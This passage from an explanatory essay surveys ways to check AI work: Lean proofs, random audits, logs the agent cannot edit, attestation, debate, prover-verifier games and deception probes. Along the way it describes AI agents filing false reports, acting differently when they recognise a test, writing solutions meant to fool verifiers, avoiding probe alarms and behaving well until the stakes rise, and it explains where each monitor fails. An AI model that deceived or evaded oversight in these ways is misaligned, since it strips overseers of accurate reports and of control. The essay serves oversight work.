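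Lean code may also prove something other than the result people care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in around 38 of 290 papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed the main theorem of each of these papers was proved in Lean would have been wrong about one time in eight.

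AI models can help check whether a statement written in Lean matches the one in the paper. Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail, a tool that uses a model only for this comparison, on 98 definitions and theorems from three projects. Ordinary software checks whether the proof is complete, so a mistake by the model can't make an unfinished proof pass as finished.

| Model used to compare statements | Items classified correctly | "Fully formalised" verdicts that were wrong | Fully formalised items it recognised |
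|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.8% | 17.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5% | 0% | 52.4% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but their errors have very different consequences for an overseer. Gemini's verdict of "fully formalised" has a likelihood ratio of about 60, yet it was wrong nearly one time in five because only 7 of the 98 items were fully formalised. GPT-6 Sol never gave that verdict wrongly, but it rejected about half of the fully formalised items, often over immaterial differences such as a rounded threshold. These percentages are rough because there were only seven such items. Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm each positive verdict.

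It is safer for people to write the statement before any AI tries to prove it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides 50 statements that people wrote by hand and reviewed, published without proofs. An AI system that proves one of them has had no influence over what counts as success. The Riemann hypothesis proof had the same advantage, because it proves a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. Companies can do the same with software by writing the requirements before an agent writes the program.

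### What experts add after the check

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if a simple enough formula turns many yes-or-no inputs into a number between 0 and 1, and the number really varies, at least one input must noticeably affect it. One consequence is that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. David Turturean found the proof in 2026 with a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, which used an unreleased Anthropic model.

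Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. These reasons support each other because they are likely to fail in different ways. Lean's kernel checks every step, while an expert may notice that a theorem is strangely easy or weaker than its title suggests.

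Four such experts explain the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise it into four main steps and connect each to earlier mathematics. They prove a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas easier to see. They used Anthropic's public models in their work, so their understanding isn't completely independent of the company whose model helped to find the proof. But they received no payment from either company, and other mathematicians can read their explanation without any AI.

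For many other results, nobody could yet offer the second reason. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that this proof had a Lean certificate but that almost no human had understood any of the new proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people who accept such a result have not followed the argument. Still, the authority is a short program that has nothing to gain from the answer, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun it.

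A proof also establishes only the statement it proves. After the Aaronson–Ambainis announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which hardly anyone had expected to exist.

Some papers specify which parts of their reasoning were formally checked. For *Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (2026), the AI model Gemini 4 Argon did most of the detailed reasoning. The proof assistant Lean checked the core conclusions of two main theorems, and an appendix lists what Lean did not check. The unchecked parts deserve no more weight than any other unchecked AI reasoning.

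Attempting a formal proof can also reveal where an argument fails. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written what he thought was a proof about magic squares, and a referee suggested that he put it into Lean. To do so, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and he discovered that he had never proved it.

### Trials in the physical world

Whether a new drug works depends on what happens in a body, so no proof can show it. Someone has to make the drug and test it. A laboratory trial doesn't depend on the AI system's reasoning or confidence, but it requires a laboratory that tests properly and reports its failures.

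Suppose an AI system designs new proteins meant to bind to, or stick to, a chosen target molecule, and only 10 percent of its designs do so in the laboratory. Such a low success rate can still be very useful if each design is cheap to test. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n designs will bind is

1 − 0.9^n

This gives 65 percent for 10 designs and 99 percent for 40. The system doesn't have to identify the good designs, because laboratory tests do that. But the designs for one difficult target may all fail for the same reason, and then testing more of them won't help. Binding in a laboratory is also only an early step towards a medicine, because it doesn't show that the protein is safe or reaches the right part of the body.

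AI can propose ideas much faster than people can physically test them. If a laboratory can run 50 tests a month and the number of monthly proposals rises from 60 to 600, the share it can test drops from 83 percent to 8 percent.

### Random audits

An overseer who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose she checks each report with probability q, and that a check always exposes a false report. One false report escapes with probability 1 − q, and k of them all escape with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

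1 − (1 − q)^k

| False reports (k) | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Checking one report in 20 will almost certainly expose an agent that files 60 false reports, but it will usually miss a single false report. Such audits are poor at preventing a rare disaster, so a company might check 2 percent of an agent's routine bookkeeping and every payment above €10,000.

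The formula overstates the chance of detection if checks can miss false reports. If a check finds only half of the false reports it examines, q in the formula becomes q / 2. With 5 percent of reports checked, the chance of catching at least one of 60 false reports falls from 95 to 78 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64 to 40 percent. Using a better reviewer can improve detection as much as doubling the sample.

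The agent must also be unable to tell which reports the overseer will check. Some models recognise tests and behave better in them, so an audit that looks different from ordinary work may show only how the agent behaves when audited. The overseer should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its work, using a random method the agent can't read or influence. If she always checks on Fridays or picks the longest reports, the calculation no longer applies.

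Finding a false report should lead to more checking. If someone audits 50 of 1,000 reports and finds one false, the best simple estimate is that about 20 of the 1,000 are false. Correcting only the one found would probably leave the other 19 in use.

### Logs the system cannot edit

An agent's own log can't independently confirm its report, because the agent wrote both. A log written by other software is separate evidence if the agent can't change it. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 400 tests and emailed a supplier, but the test server recorded 180 tests and the mail server has no record of the email. The overseer can see that the report is wrong without understanding the agent's code.

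A missing entry can be very strong evidence that an AI agent didn't do something. If a mail server records 99.9 percent of the messages it sends, a missing record is 1,000 times as likely if the agent never sent the email as if it did. This holds only if the agent has no other way to send email and lacks permission to turn off the recording, which people sometimes grant by accident when they give it broad access to a system. The kind of tamper-evident log described earlier will reveal deleted entries, but it can't record an action that never passed through it.

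Logs are easiest to use when reports make specific claims. Software can compare "I ran the payroll tests at 14:05 and all 400 passed" with the logs, but "I tested the program thoroughly" is too vague to check. A company can require agents to report specifics and have ordinary software compare every report with the logs. The comparison shows whether the tests ran and what the result was, but not whether they were good tests.

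### Attested runs

Attestation can show which AI model and software produced an answer. This can help a customer who is paying for an expensive model check that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper one. It can also help a regulator confirm that a company ran a safety test on the model it released rather than on a better-behaved version. But an attacker with physical access to the server may be able to forge the attestation.

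A valid attestation does not show whether an answer is right. A model's correct and incorrect answers come with equally good attestations, so the likelihood ratio for correctness is 1. Attestation helps indirectly, because an overseer who has a record of the model's accuracy can at least use it to check that the model and its instructions are still the same.

### Debate and prover-verifier training

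Many answers are too long for a person to check but depend on a few key points. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose errors in the other's case, while a person judges. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Suppose a manager asks two AI systems whether a 200-page contract lets her company leave with 30 days' notice. One answers yes and quotes clause 14. The other quotes clause 92, which removes that right during the first two years. She now has to read only those two clauses and check when the contract began. If she had asked only one system, she might not have learned about clause 92.

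In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story the judges had not read. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. With debate, judges were therefore about 7 times as likely to pick an answer if it was right as if it was wrong (0.88 / 0.12), compared with 1.5 times without it. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges could rely on the quoted text without trusting the debaters.

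Debate helps less when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. The results on tasks of this kind were mixed. Debate also can't expose an error that both systems share, and two copies of one model may share many. If neither has noticed that a law changed last year, both will argue from the old law, and the manager won't learn of the change from the debate.

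Prover-verifier training aims to make a single system's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They also trained a larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept in a helpful role, and wrong solutions that would fool it in a deceptive role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The method therefore helps an overseer who knows that her system was trained in the helpful role, but could harm one who receives work from a system trained to deceive.

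The researchers knew which solutions were right because school mathematics has answer keys. Most of the questions an overseer especially needs help with have no answer key.

### Readings of a model's internal activity

An AI model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and its developer can record them while it writes. A probe is a simple formula that looks for a pattern in these numbers. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, then find weights that separate them:

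score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ

Here each a is an activation and each w is its weight. If the score for a new answer is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the answer as possibly deceptive. The probe doesn't use the model's own account of its honesty.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a model from Meta in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers. A deceptive answer was therefore at least 95 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one, and an ordinary answer was about 20 times as likely to go unflagged as a deceptive one (0.99 / 0.05).

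These are among the best ratios for any check on a model's honesty, but many alarms would still be false if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, an alarm raises the odds of deception only to about 1 to 10. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence. Their deceptive examples came from situations that researchers had staged, and a probe may miss kinds of deception that nobody has thought to stage. A model trained to avoid alarms might also learn to deceive in a way that doesn't produce the pattern.

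A probe for deception can't detect an honest mistake. For example, a model that gets a tax rule wrong may show no sign of deception when it reports the wrong figure. Most overseers also have no access to the activations that the probe reads, so they have to rely on the developer to run the probe and report the results truthfully.

### Claims with no cheap check

These methods can't confirm some claims in time to be useful. If an AI system advises a company to enter the Brazilian market, the result may not be clear for five years. Even then, one result is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, because luck also affects how a plan turns out.

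Suppose good advice leads to success 60 percent of the time and bad advice 40 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds that the system gives good advice by only 1.5, and one failure cancels it. Starting from even odds, the company would need eight more successes than failures to reach odds of about 25 to 1. A good adviser averages three successes and two failures in every five decisions, so this would take around 40 decisions. Few companies make 40 comparable strategic choices before their adviser or their market changes.

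A system's account of its own aims is even harder to check. If an agent says it doesn't want more control, its overseer learns almost nothing, because an agent that did want control would have good reason to say the same. Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence when the system may recognise that it is being tested, and probes detect only patterns that researchers already know how to look for.

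The overseer can still limit how much depends on such a claim, for example by trying the advice on a small scale first. Suppose a system recommends replacing a supplier, and the company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this would save €300,000 and a 20 percent chance that it would cost €2 million. Switching at once has an expected loss of €160,000 (0.8 × 300,000 − 0.2 × 2,000,000). If the company first moves only 5 percent of its orders, a bad supplier costs it €100,000. Assuming the trial reliably shows whether the supplier is good, and ignoring the delay, the expected result becomes a gain of €220,000 (0.8 × 300,000 − 0.2 × 100,000), even though the company has learned nothing more about the system's reasoning.

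Small steps don't help when the harm appears only at full scale. Good results from small steps are also weak evidence about a system that might behave well only until the stakes are high, like a seller who fills 200 small orders honestly before cheating on a large one.

Delaying a decision gives other evidence time to arrive, such as a competitor's results or a second opinion from people who have not seen the AI's advice. Delay is a poor choice when waiting is dangerous, as it would be during an epidemic. A company can also prefer actions it can undo, such as keeping its old accounting system running for three months after an agent installs a new one. The company should itself test switching back, because the assurance that it can do so may also be an unchecked claim from the agent.

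When none of this is possible, the overseer can decide as if the system had never made the claim. For example, she should not give an agent control of the company's bank accounts if the safety of doing so depends on the agent's description of its own aims being true.
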